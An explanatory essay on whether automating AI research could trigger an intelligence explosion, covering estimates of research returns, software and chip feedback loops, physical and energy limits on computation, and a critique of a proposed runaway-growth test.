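Part of the growth in horizons comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing if the number of chips were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, and that part alone would still shrink the human share by about 69% a year. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case, machines at first take over only about 4% of the remaining human tasks a year. This difference explains much of the gap between their slow explosion and Tadepalli's high capability returns. But Jones and Tonetti's estimate covers a whole industry, including physical work, while people can do METR's tasks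 at a computer.

### What are the two returns?

Efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates continuous annual growth rates of 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort, which gives returns of 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of running open models, because running costs determine how many AI researchers the chips can support. That estimate alone would give returns of about 1.36. The lowest of the four, which counts only improvements whose value doesn't depend on scale, would give about 0.1.

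Capability returns combine the Pareto exponent (1.31), software's share of horizon growth (0.46) and the growth rate of horizons (1.93):

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges he considered plausible.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
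| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | – | – | 49% |

In another 37% of draws, only capability returns are above 1, so efficiency grows too slowly for an explosion. In 7%, only efficiency returns are above 1, and in the remaining 7%, neither is.

Tadepalli's 49% is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give another figure. He doesn't treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, and writes that even if the model is right, data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability. Some of the inputs also cover different periods. The growth in research staff is mostly since late 2022, while the estimate of running costs covers April 2024 to November 2025.

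He puts more trust in the result that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws. This depends only on which of the two returns is lower, and research effort appears in both, so an error in its growth rate doesn't change which is lower. But capability's lead is smaller than the central estimates suggest. Its median across the draws is 2.01, not 3.45, because the ranges for σ and the Pareto exponent extend much further below the central values than above them.

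The outcome depends most on how fast efficiency grows. Both returns are above 1 in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. Knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would barely reduce the uncertainty. That applies only within Tadepalli's ranges, and assumes that time horizons are a sound guide to how much research AI can do.

### Does task length show what AI can do?

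The Pareto exponent is estimated from only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent falls from 1.31 to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon removes 30% of the remaining human work instead of 60%. With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns would still be about 1.4, but they would be only about 0.5 if tasks were also strict complements.

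METR's tasks also aren't a representative sample of AI research. Its staff chose tasks they could score and have people complete, whereas a research project can take months. Anthropic may have a better sample. Tadepalli notes that the company has sorted its own R&D into 378 categories and rated how far AI has taken over each, but it published only totals, so he couldn't use the ratings.

Equal increases in task length don't always represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To the extent that models crossed this easy range after 2023, the recent growth in horizons overstates future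 growth.

Some tasks may be hard for AI because they require judgement, not because they are long. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than in METR's tests, and that the gap is growing.

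A constant gap would have little effect on Tadepalli's estimate, because capability returns depend on how fast horizons grow, not on how long they are. If real-world horizons grow more slowly, the returns are lower. It would be a more serious problem if AI never mastered judgement, because the human share of research would then stop shrinking. If 1% of research always needed people, progress could still accelerate at first, but the ceiling would stay at about 134,000-fold with a σ of 0.61, or 100-fold for strict complements.

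AI systems might instead become better at judgement than any person. Tadepalli's model treats this only as higher efficiency on a task that AI can already do, which makes better decisions equivalent to more decisions. He acknowledges that the model therefore leaves out an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

### The missing experiments

In Tadepalli's model, chips only run AI researchers. He leaves out the computing power that experiments need, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If both of his conditions are met, AI labour can therefore grow fast enough for an explosion, but the company may still lack the computing power to test all the resulting ideas.

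Experiments could limit research in the same way as tasks that only people can do, but better AI wouldn't remove this limit, because an experiment needs chips whether a person or an AI system designs it.

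## Can software and hardware improvements together cross the threshold?

A fixed supply of computing power can hold back an explosion driven by software alone, but AI systems can also work on increasing the supply. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops:

- *Software:* AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods.
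- *Chip technology:* AI systems take over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. Chips get better, but the number of factories stays the same.
- *Chip production:* Robots mine the raw materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows.

Better software, better chips and more chips all give a company more AI labour, which it can put to work on any of the three. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself may therefore accelerate when joined to another.

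### Two weak loops

Suppose *r* is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chip technology. If AI systems improve only software, each doubling of cumulative research makes software 1.62 times as efficient (2^0.7), so the same chips run 1.62 times as many AI researchers. If they improve only chip technology, each doubling gives 1.41 times as many researchers (2^0.5). Both are less than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

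If AI systems work on both software and hardware, the gains multiply. Software 1.62 times as efficient, on chips 1.41 times as powerful, runs about 2.3 times as many researchers. Multiplying the gains is the same as adding the doublings, so the combined *r* is 0.7 + 0.5, or 1.2. The table shows the long-run pattern if λ is 0.6 for both kinds of research and every improvement takes effect immediately.

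| What AI improves | *r* | Length of each doubling of AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.7 | 20% longer than the last |
| Chip technology only | 0.5 | 52% longer than the last |
| Both | 1.2 | 7% shorter than the last |

Simple addition works here because better software and better chips raise AI labour equally, and that labour helps both kinds of research. When some of these effects are stronger than others, the general condition uses a matrix. Each entry is the number of doublings in the row's technology that one doubling of the column's technology eventually produces.

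| | From one doubling of software | From one doubling of chip technology |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of software | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Doublings of chip technology | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is above 1. For example, if software improves by 7 doublings and chips by 5, these 12 doublings lead to 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 further doublings in software and 12 × 0.5 = 6 in chips. Both are 1.2 times their previous values, and this factor of 1.2 is the eigenvalue. Burtsev applies the same test to companies that learn from one another.

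Whether the eigenvalue exceeds 1 also depends on how much AI contributes to chip research. If AI systems could do only some of that research and the entries in the bottom row fell to 0.3, the eigenvalue would be exactly 1. If AI systems contributed nothing, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, and better software would not speed up the development of better chips.

### How strong is each loop?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) add up *r* in the same way in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a research note they call rough. They put *r* at around 1 for software, and cite an estimate of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

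For chip technology, they start from historical data on how much computing power a dollar buys, which give an *r* of about 5. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chip density imply nearly the same value, since each doubling of density raised the research effort needed by only 15%. The note then makes several adjustments:

1. Human thought makes up perhaps 60% of the inputs to chip research, and AI labour would add only to that part. This lowers *r* to 3.
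2. Better chips let a company train a more capable system as well as run more copies of it, which might double *r* to 6.
3. Researchers will use up the easier ideas, which lowers *r* to perhaps 4.
4. Some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, which lowers *r* further, though the note still puts it comfortably above 1.

Only the starting figure comes directly from data. The second adjustment relies on Davidson's rough conversion from training compute to research labour, but even without it, *r* would still be about 2 after the third. The first adjustment is a bigger concern, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratory equipment. If it can't, the shortage would cap progress in chip research, as a shortage of experiments might cap progress in software.

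The argument for chip production is simpler. Once robots can do all the work of building robots and factories, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build more, which already gives an *r* of 1. Any improvement the robots make to their own design raises *r* further. Scarce raw materials could bring it below 1, although innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

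The note gives these rough odds that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles:

| Feedback loops | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Chip technology alone | 65% |
| Chip production alone | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

If the first two loops were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one was strong enough alone. Including cases in which both were too weak alone but strong enough together would raise the figure. The note's 75% is lower because the loops would tend to fail together. For example, all three would be weak if greater intelligence did little for research.

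### Feedback through the whole economy

Developing and making chips costs money, so the hardware loops also depend on how much the economy can invest. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the hardware loops and investment together. In its network of research sectors, progress in one sector raises productivity in others. Automation strengthens both this technological feedback and an economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning super-exponential, if the two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns.

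In a later column about the model, Davidson and colleagues express the condition in terms of money. Growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI systems ultimately produces more than a dollar of output. Checking this requires knowing labour's share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks in each sector that AI can do.

Full automation isn't necessary in this model, as a simplified version with only two loops shows. If AI does 20% of research tasks, and the tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas formula, then 1% more AI labour raises research input by 0.2%, so each loop has 20% of its full strength. With an *r* of 1 for software and 4 for chips, the sum is (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 4), or exactly 1. In the full model, which also has feedback through production and investment, the threshold is 13% automation if AI takes over the same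 share of tasks in every sector.

The effect of automation rises steeply as the economy nears that threshold. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating 13% would be enough to make growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in hardware than in other sectors.

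These percentages are probably too low for a real economy, because the Cobb–Douglas formula rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. AI could overcome such bottlenecks by automating more tasks fast enough, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

### Six years or many decades

Even if the condition holds, it doesn't determine when growth becomes fast. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Output then reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and they describe it as a back-of-the-envelope illustration. They also warn that when feedback is only just above the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge.

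The single-loop growth equation shows how sensitive the date is. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes one year.

| Combined *r* | Tenth doubling | Equation diverges after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.54 years | 15 years |
| 1.02 | 0.93 years | 123 years |

With an *r* of 1.02, the tenth doubling takes only 7% less time than the first. Growth measured over that decade would be almost indistinguishable from steady exponential growth, even though the economy was above the threshold throughout.

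### How quickly each loop turns

The growth equation also leaves out delays. The main delay for software is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that existing factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but that printing as many new chips as there are old ones would take about 12 months. They base the 12-month figure on how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate from more recent data that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. This suggests a faster turnover, although the growth includes better chips as well as more of them.

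These estimates start from a finished chip design that an existing factory can make. Advances in chip printing take longer, because ASML has to build new machines and chipmakers have to install them before production begins. New factories take years to build.

AI systems will probably also take over the three kinds of work at different times. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect software research to come first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research is more varied, needs physical experiments, and relies on specialised knowledge that experienced researchers outside the AI companies pass on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

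### Why a year and a decade can give different answers

The two weak loops from earlier, with an *r* of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, illustrate the effect of the delays. Suppose software takes one month to double at first, and the initial AI workforce would need two years to double the power of chip designs. Suppose also that companies replace all their chips every two years, with designs that are two years old by then.

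| Years | Power of each chip | Software doublings | Software doublings if chips never improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 3–4 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 5–6 | 16 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| 7–8 | 84 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 9–10 | 2,500 | 10.1 | 1.2 |

Software improves about 110-fold in the first year, but each doubling takes longer than the last until the first AI-designed chips arrive after four years. These chips are 16 times as powerful because the AI workforce that designed them had grown more than 800-fold in its first two years. In the last two years of the decade, software doubles about ten times, slightly more than in the first two. Progress comes in bursts because the chips arrive in batches.

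The later rows are the least realistic, because the example doesn't slow chip design as it approaches physical limits. But the early rows show why a forecast needs to specify a time period. Over one year, nearly all the chips a company can use come from existing designs and factories, so whether AI progress accelerates by itself depends on *r* for software. Over a decade, all three loops have time to operate, so it depends on their combined strength. A sceptic who expects software progress to fizzle out within a year and an economist who expects explosive growth within ten could both be right.

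If *r* for software alone is above 1, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect software to drive most of the early progress even if AI takes over chip research at the same time, because better software can speed up further AI research long before new chips can. An explosion that needs better chips is therefore likely to be less sudden, since it would happen only if software improvements alone were too weak to cause one.

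The delays might also shrink. In one of their scenarios, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI systems find much faster ways to make chips and build factories. The hardware loops then start fast, before software progress has noticeably slowed. The two-year delay in the example would no longer apply, and acceleration that would otherwise take a decade to appear could follow directly from the software explosion.

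## What limits do physics and energy place on computation?

Better chips and more factories can speed up AI research, but physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy and matter can do. The highest limit would allow a kilogram of matter to compute more than 10³² times as fast as today's chips, but a shortage of electricity could hold AI companies back within a few years.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

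In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much energy a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit, a unit of information that can be 0 or 1. The minimum is:

*E* = *k* · *T* · ln 2

*k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, or 27 °C, the minimum energy to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

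In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd explains why erasing information takes energy. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states into one. So when a memory cell that held either 0 or 1 is reset to 0, the information about its earlier state must move elsewhere. When it goes into the random motion of nearby molecules, it heats them.

Only operations that lose information have this minimum energy use. AND takes two bits and returns one, and a result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so a computer can undo it. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps. It would keep its intermediate results, copy the answer, and then run backwards to return the rest of its memory to its starting state without erasing anything.

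Reversible computing could therefore go beyond Landauer's limit, although a real machine would still produce some heat because noise causes errors, and correcting them requires erasing the record of what went wrong. Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that give off considerably less heat than ordinary ones. But these circuits save energy by charging and discharging gradually, which makes them slow, and using them widely would require substantially redesigning chips.

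Refrigerating a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The erasure itself takes a hundredth as much energy at 3 K as at 300 K, but pumping the heat out to a room at 300 K uses at least as much energy as the colder computer saves.

### How fast can a kilogram compute?

Even a reversible computer has a maximum speed. Each operation has to move it from one physical state to a clearly different one, and quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can make that change.

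In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used this idea to estimate the maximum rate at which matter can process information. He divided the energy in a kilogram of matter (*mc*²) by Planck's constant (*h*) to get about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's own bound uses a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which limits a system with average energy *E* to 4*E*/*h* operations per second. For one kilogram this is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, exactly four times Bremermann's figure.

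Dividing the work among more components doesn't raise this maximum. If a computer spreads the same energy over twice as many logic gates, each gate runs at half the speed.

A computer at Lloyd's limit would have to convert all its matter into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

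Lloyd also estimates how fast ordinary matter could compute if each atomic nucleus stored one bit. A kilogram has about 10²⁵ nuclei, and the natural interactions between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ per second in total. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, though, the kilogram would give off nearly 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A computer that erases bits would therefore be limited by heat long before it reached the quantum limit on speed.

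### Signals across a large machine

No signal can travel faster than light. Nvidia's H100 chip runs 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Components further apart than that can't exchange results within a cycle, so a large machine has to let its parts work independently much of the time.

Signal delays matter more as components get faster. In Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, which is 10 centimetres wide, each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed the machine. Getting information in and out would also be slow. At 10¹² bits per second, reading a memory of 10²³ bits would take thousands of years.

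Delays add up in AI training because each step starts from the result of the previous one. The table is for a hypothetical training run of a million steps, where signals must cross the machine and return once per step at the speed of light.

| Width of the machine | Round trip for light | Delay over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres (a data centre) | 2 microseconds | 2 seconds |
| 20,000 km (halfway round the Earth) | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
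| 300 million km (the Earth's orbit) | 33 minutes | 63 years |

Real delays are longer, since signals travel more slowly in cables and one training step can require many exchanges. By Ord's argument, any fixed minimum delay rules out singular growth. But inside one building the delay is so short that it would barely slow an intelligence explosion. The delay would matter much more for a machine that spread out to collect more of the Sun's energy, and such a machine would have to work as many separate computers.

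### How efficient can present chips become?

Almost all current processors use CMOS, a technology in which transistors switch electric charge on and off. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient this technology could become. Their model adds the energy used by transistors to the energy used by the wires between them:

energy per operation = *N* · *Q* + *N* · *C* · *L* · *V*²

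*N* is the number of transistors that switch, and the model assumes that each charges one wire. *Q* is the energy per switch, *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt), *L* is the average wire length and *V* is the voltage.

Ho and colleagues chose a range for each quantity:

- *Switches:* A compact circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 10% switch at a time. That gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. The upper end is 3,000, because real chips also need control circuits.
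- *Energy per switch:* This is between about 10 and 350 times Landauer's minimum. A transistor closer to the minimum would be unreliable, because random heat would often change its state.
- *Wires:* Capacitance per metre hasn't fallen meaningfully in one or two decades, but Ho and colleagues allow for up to a tenfold reduction. They also assume that wires can get shorter as transistors shrink.
- *Voltage:* Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the range goes down to 0.1. Lower voltages are possible in theory, but complex circuits would probably make too many errors.

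They left out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when idle, after finding that it would probably be negligible in an optimised chip.

Random draws from these ranges give a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. The energy needed to multiply numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is a factor of about five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

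Later work has reused this estimate without clearly improving on it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adopts almost the same limit. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ho and colleagues for a much more pessimistic limit of about 100 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). But Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out to about 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.2 for a 4-bit one. They estimate that the arithmetic in a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules on present chips, so 100 is closer to current energy use than to their estimated limit.

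*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 1–100 femtojoules per operation as the target for hardware beyond digital CMOS, but Ho and colleagues' estimate for CMOS falls inside that range. Researchers therefore disagree about whether conventional chips can become that efficient. This matters because a new kind of hardware would take longer to develop and manufacture.

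### How many doublings remain?

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the efficiency of current AI hardware at about 10¹² operations per joule, or one picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) per operation. This round figure is a suitable starting point for 16-bit arithmetic.

Comparing a chip's energy use per operation with Landauer's limit requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume about 10 for 8-bit arithmetic. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses 8 bits, and they allow a little more for intermediate steps. By the same reasoning, a 16-bit operation erases about 20 bits. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, it needs at least about 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Present chips use about 17 million times as much, or roughly 2²⁴ times, so their energy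 efficiency could double about 24 more times before reaching the limit.

Bremermann's and Lloyd's limits concern computing speed per kilogram, so they need a different comparison. Suppose a chip weighs one kilogram with its packaging, uses one kilowatt, and performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, each requiring 1,000 elementary logic steps. It then performs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

| Limit | Possible improvement | Doublings left |
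|---|---|---|
| CMOS, central estimate | 290-fold | 8 |
| Landauer, with 100 times the minimum energy for reliability | 170,000-fold | 17 |
| Landauer | 17 million-fold | 24 |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10²²-fold | 73 |
| Bremermann | 1.4 × 10³²-fold | 107 |
| Lloyd, all matter turned into energy | 5.4 × 10³²-fold | 109 |

The first three rows measure energy efficiency and the others measure speed. A tenfold error in any assumption changes the result by only about 3.3 doublings. That hardly matters in the last three rows, but it is a large part of the distance to the CMOS limit. Davidson and colleagues start from a more efficient chip, at 10¹³ operations per joule, and find that about 21 or 22 doublings remain before Landauer's limit.

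Ho and colleagues report that energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, chips would reach the central estimate of the CMOS limit in about 22 years and Landauer's limit in about 65. If AI systems made chip development ten times as fast, chips would reach the CMOS limit in about two years. They would reach Landauer's limit in six to seven years if the AI systems also found a replacement for CMOS.

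### Electricity, chip factories and cooling

Practical limits are much closer. In early 2025 Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. They thought the share could perhaps rise 100-fold, to 10–30%.

The world's AI computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, by the estimate cited earlier. If that pace continued and chip efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, AI's electricity use would double about every nine months and rise 100-fold in about five years, reaching the limit around 2030. After that, AI computing could grow only as fast as the electricity supply and chip efficiency allowed.

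More electricity would raise the limit on computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and that collecting the Sun's whole output in space could supply a billion times more than that. These estimates don't cover how quickly anyone could build the equipment to collect the energy.

Newer chips also use more power. The H100 uses about 700 watts, Nvidia's B200 about 1,000, and its R200 between 1,800 and 2,300. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* notes that because of this increase, R200 chips don't always perform more operations per joule than the previous generation. If a company can't get more electricity, a faster chip helps only when it also performs more operations per joule.

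Suppose a data centre has a gigawatt of electricity and its cooling system removes four joules of heat for every joule it uses. Cooling then takes a fifth of the supply, and the remaining 800 megawatts can run 400,000 chips at two kilowatts each. If factories make a million such chips a year, each year's output needs another 2.5 gigawatts to run and cool. The number of working chips can grow only as fast as the scarcer of chips and electricity allows, and expanding the supply of either takes time.

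A chip currently costs much more than the electricity it uses. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 in 2023, and the cost of powering it for five years at roughly $3,000, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the chip were free, the total cost would fall only about 11-fold. Any further saving would require cheaper electricity or more efficient chips.

*GATE* allows for a much larger gain, of up to 100,000-fold in computing per dollar. But its calculation implies an electricity price of about one cent per kilowatt-hour. At Ho and colleagues' price, the maximum gain would be 10,000-fold. *GATE* also says that other bottlenecks could stop progress before computing reaches this limit.

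Cooling becomes harder as chips get more powerful and sit closer together. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. A data centre must pump about 24 tonnes of water per second to carry away a gigawatt of heat if the water warms by 10 °C. A block of chips twice as wide, deep and high produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface area. Spreading the chips out makes cooling easier but requires longer wires, which use more energy and delay signals.

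### Do limits rule out an intelligence explosion?

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later turned to brain research, has argued that there will be no singularity because computers can get only so large and so fast. He accepts that self-improvement could make progress "a bit faster", but thinks it would end up in the same place.

Hawkins is right that growth can't continue to infinity, but an intelligence explosion requires only sustained acceleration. Davidson and colleagues agree that progress must eventually level off, and argue that what matters is how far away the limits are. A distant limit would eventually stop an explosion but wouldn't prevent one from starting.

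In the earlier growth equation, with an *r* of 1.2, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to *A*^0.1, where *A* is the level of technology. If a ceiling *K* slows progress by a further factor of (1 − *A*/*K*), the percentage growth rate rises only while *K* is more than 11 times *A*.

If the ceiling is only ten times the starting level, progress never accelerates, and Hawkins's argument rules out an explosion as well as infinite growth. If the ceiling is 290 times the starting level, which is the distance to the CMOS limit, progress accelerates until technology has improved 26-fold, but the growth rate peaks only about 27% above its starting value. If it is 17 million times the starting level, the distance to Landauer's limit, progress accelerates until technology has improved about 1.5 million-fold, and the growth rate nearly quadruples. These results depend on the assumed formula.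 Returns to research could fall well before technology nears the ceiling, which would end the acceleration sooner.

The human brain provides some evidence that physical limits don't lie just above human-level AI. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts. A B200 GPU uses as much power as 50 brains, and a gigawatt could power 50 million. Physics therefore allows human-level thought with very little power, but this doesn't show that AI developers will learn to match the brain's efficiency.

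Hawkins's claim that self-improvement would reach the same end point only a bit faster is also an assumption. At their recent rate of improvement, chips would take about 65 years to reach Landauer's limit. If AI systems got them there in five years, the effect on the world would be very different.

### Can physical limits provide a safety test?

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to turn physical limits into tests that could rule out runaway growth at a particular company or data centre. They define runaway growth as capability, or its rate of improvement, reaching infinity in a finite time. The tests would use records of power, data transfer and benchmark scores.

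Their central condition is:

d*I*/d*t* ≤ Φ(*I*) · φ(*t*)

Jafari and colleagues prove that a system's capability, *I*, can't become infinite in a finite time if two conditions hold. The first is that φ(*t*), the limit set by whichever is scarcest of power, memory speed and data-link speed, stays finite. The second is that Φ(*I*), which represents how much a more capable system speeds up improvement with the same physical resources, grows no faster than roughly in proportion to *I*. They calculate the power limit in φ(*t*) from Landauer's minimum.

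The theorem is sound, but a limit on power alone doesn't meet its conditions. If φ(*t*) is fixed at 1 and Φ(*I*) is *I*², capability follows the earlier equation and goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time, even though power never increases. A fixed power supply would prevent this if each erased bit could add at most a fixed amount of capability, but in the formula that amount can rise as the system improves. The result therefore depends on how strongly capability speeds up further improvement, which physical limits don't determine.

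Meeting the condition also wouldn't rule out an intelligence explosion. In Ord's example, where the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, progress keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite in finite time. Jafari and colleagues give an example meant to show capability growing faster than any fixed exponential without becoming infinite. But the example assumes that both investment and its cumulative effect on the growth of capability become infinite at a finite date, so capability would become infinite by that date too.

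Jafari and colleagues' practical test measures the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. A result above 1% would be a sign of runaway growth. Adding a constant to every capability score changes this result, although they claim it doesn't. Suppose a system's score rises from 1 to 4 while its speed of improvement quadruples. The result is 1%, just within the safe range. If we add 10 to every score, capability rises only from 11 to 14 while speed still quadruples, and the result jumps to about 5.7%. Their method sets capability to zero at a chosen reference date, so the choice of date can determine whether a system passes.

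The proposed measure of capability also has a maximum. It compares a system's error rate on a benchmark with the lowest rate any system could achieve. Once a system reaches that rate, its score can't rise further, so capability measured this way can't become infinite. The system could still become far more productive at research without any change in its score.

Jafari and colleagues would also treat a failure to detect runaway growth as evidence of safety, provided the physical condition holds. But noisy data can easily hide runaway growth. In the earlier example with an *r* of 1.2, the speed of improvement rises by 1.1% for each 1% rise in technology. Suppose the measurements of speed vary as much as capability does, both on a logarithmic scale. By the paper's formula, an 80% chance of detecting runaway growth at the usual 5% significance level would then require about 620 independent observations,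 or more than 50 years of monthly observations. Jafari and colleagues illustrate their framework only with simplified equations and don't apply the test to any company's records.

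## How far could progress go before it fades?

Future chips could use far less energy per operation than today's, but a software intelligence explosion would have to run on the chips that exist when it starts. Its ceiling would be the best software those chips could run. Landauer's limit can be calculated from a temperature and a physical constant, but nobody knows how to calculate the software ceiling, because no comparable theory gives the least computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. Some limit must exist, because no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a leading scientist. Estimates of how far away the limit is rely heavily on guesswork.

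The most detailed estimate comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They consider a company that has just automated all its AI research, which they define as having AI that could replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate how much more efficient the training of such a system could become.

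### From human learning to the ceiling

Davidson and Houlden start with the human brain. If it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, then 30 years of learning (about 10⁹ seconds) takes 10²⁴ operations. They assume that training the automated researcher takes 10²⁸ operations, which makes human learning 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, as efficient. Because both figures are uncertain, they allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

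Human learning isn't the ceiling either. The table shows their guesses at how much more efficient than the brain a learning system could be.

| Source of improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| More training data | 10 to 100,000-fold |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better material | 3 to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100-fold |
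| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10-fold |
| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30-fold |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10-fold |

The largest gain relies on the rule that a language model should learn from about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, its closest equivalent to parameters, but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data if it processes one per second for 30 years. By that rule, the brain has far too little data for its size. Davidson and Houlden concede that the best ratio for a brain could be completely different.

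Multiplying the low guesses together gives a gain of about 4 orders of magnitude, and the high guesses give about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated researcher.

Such gains would be much larger than any on record. The largest gain Davidson and Houlden cite is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. They call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty".

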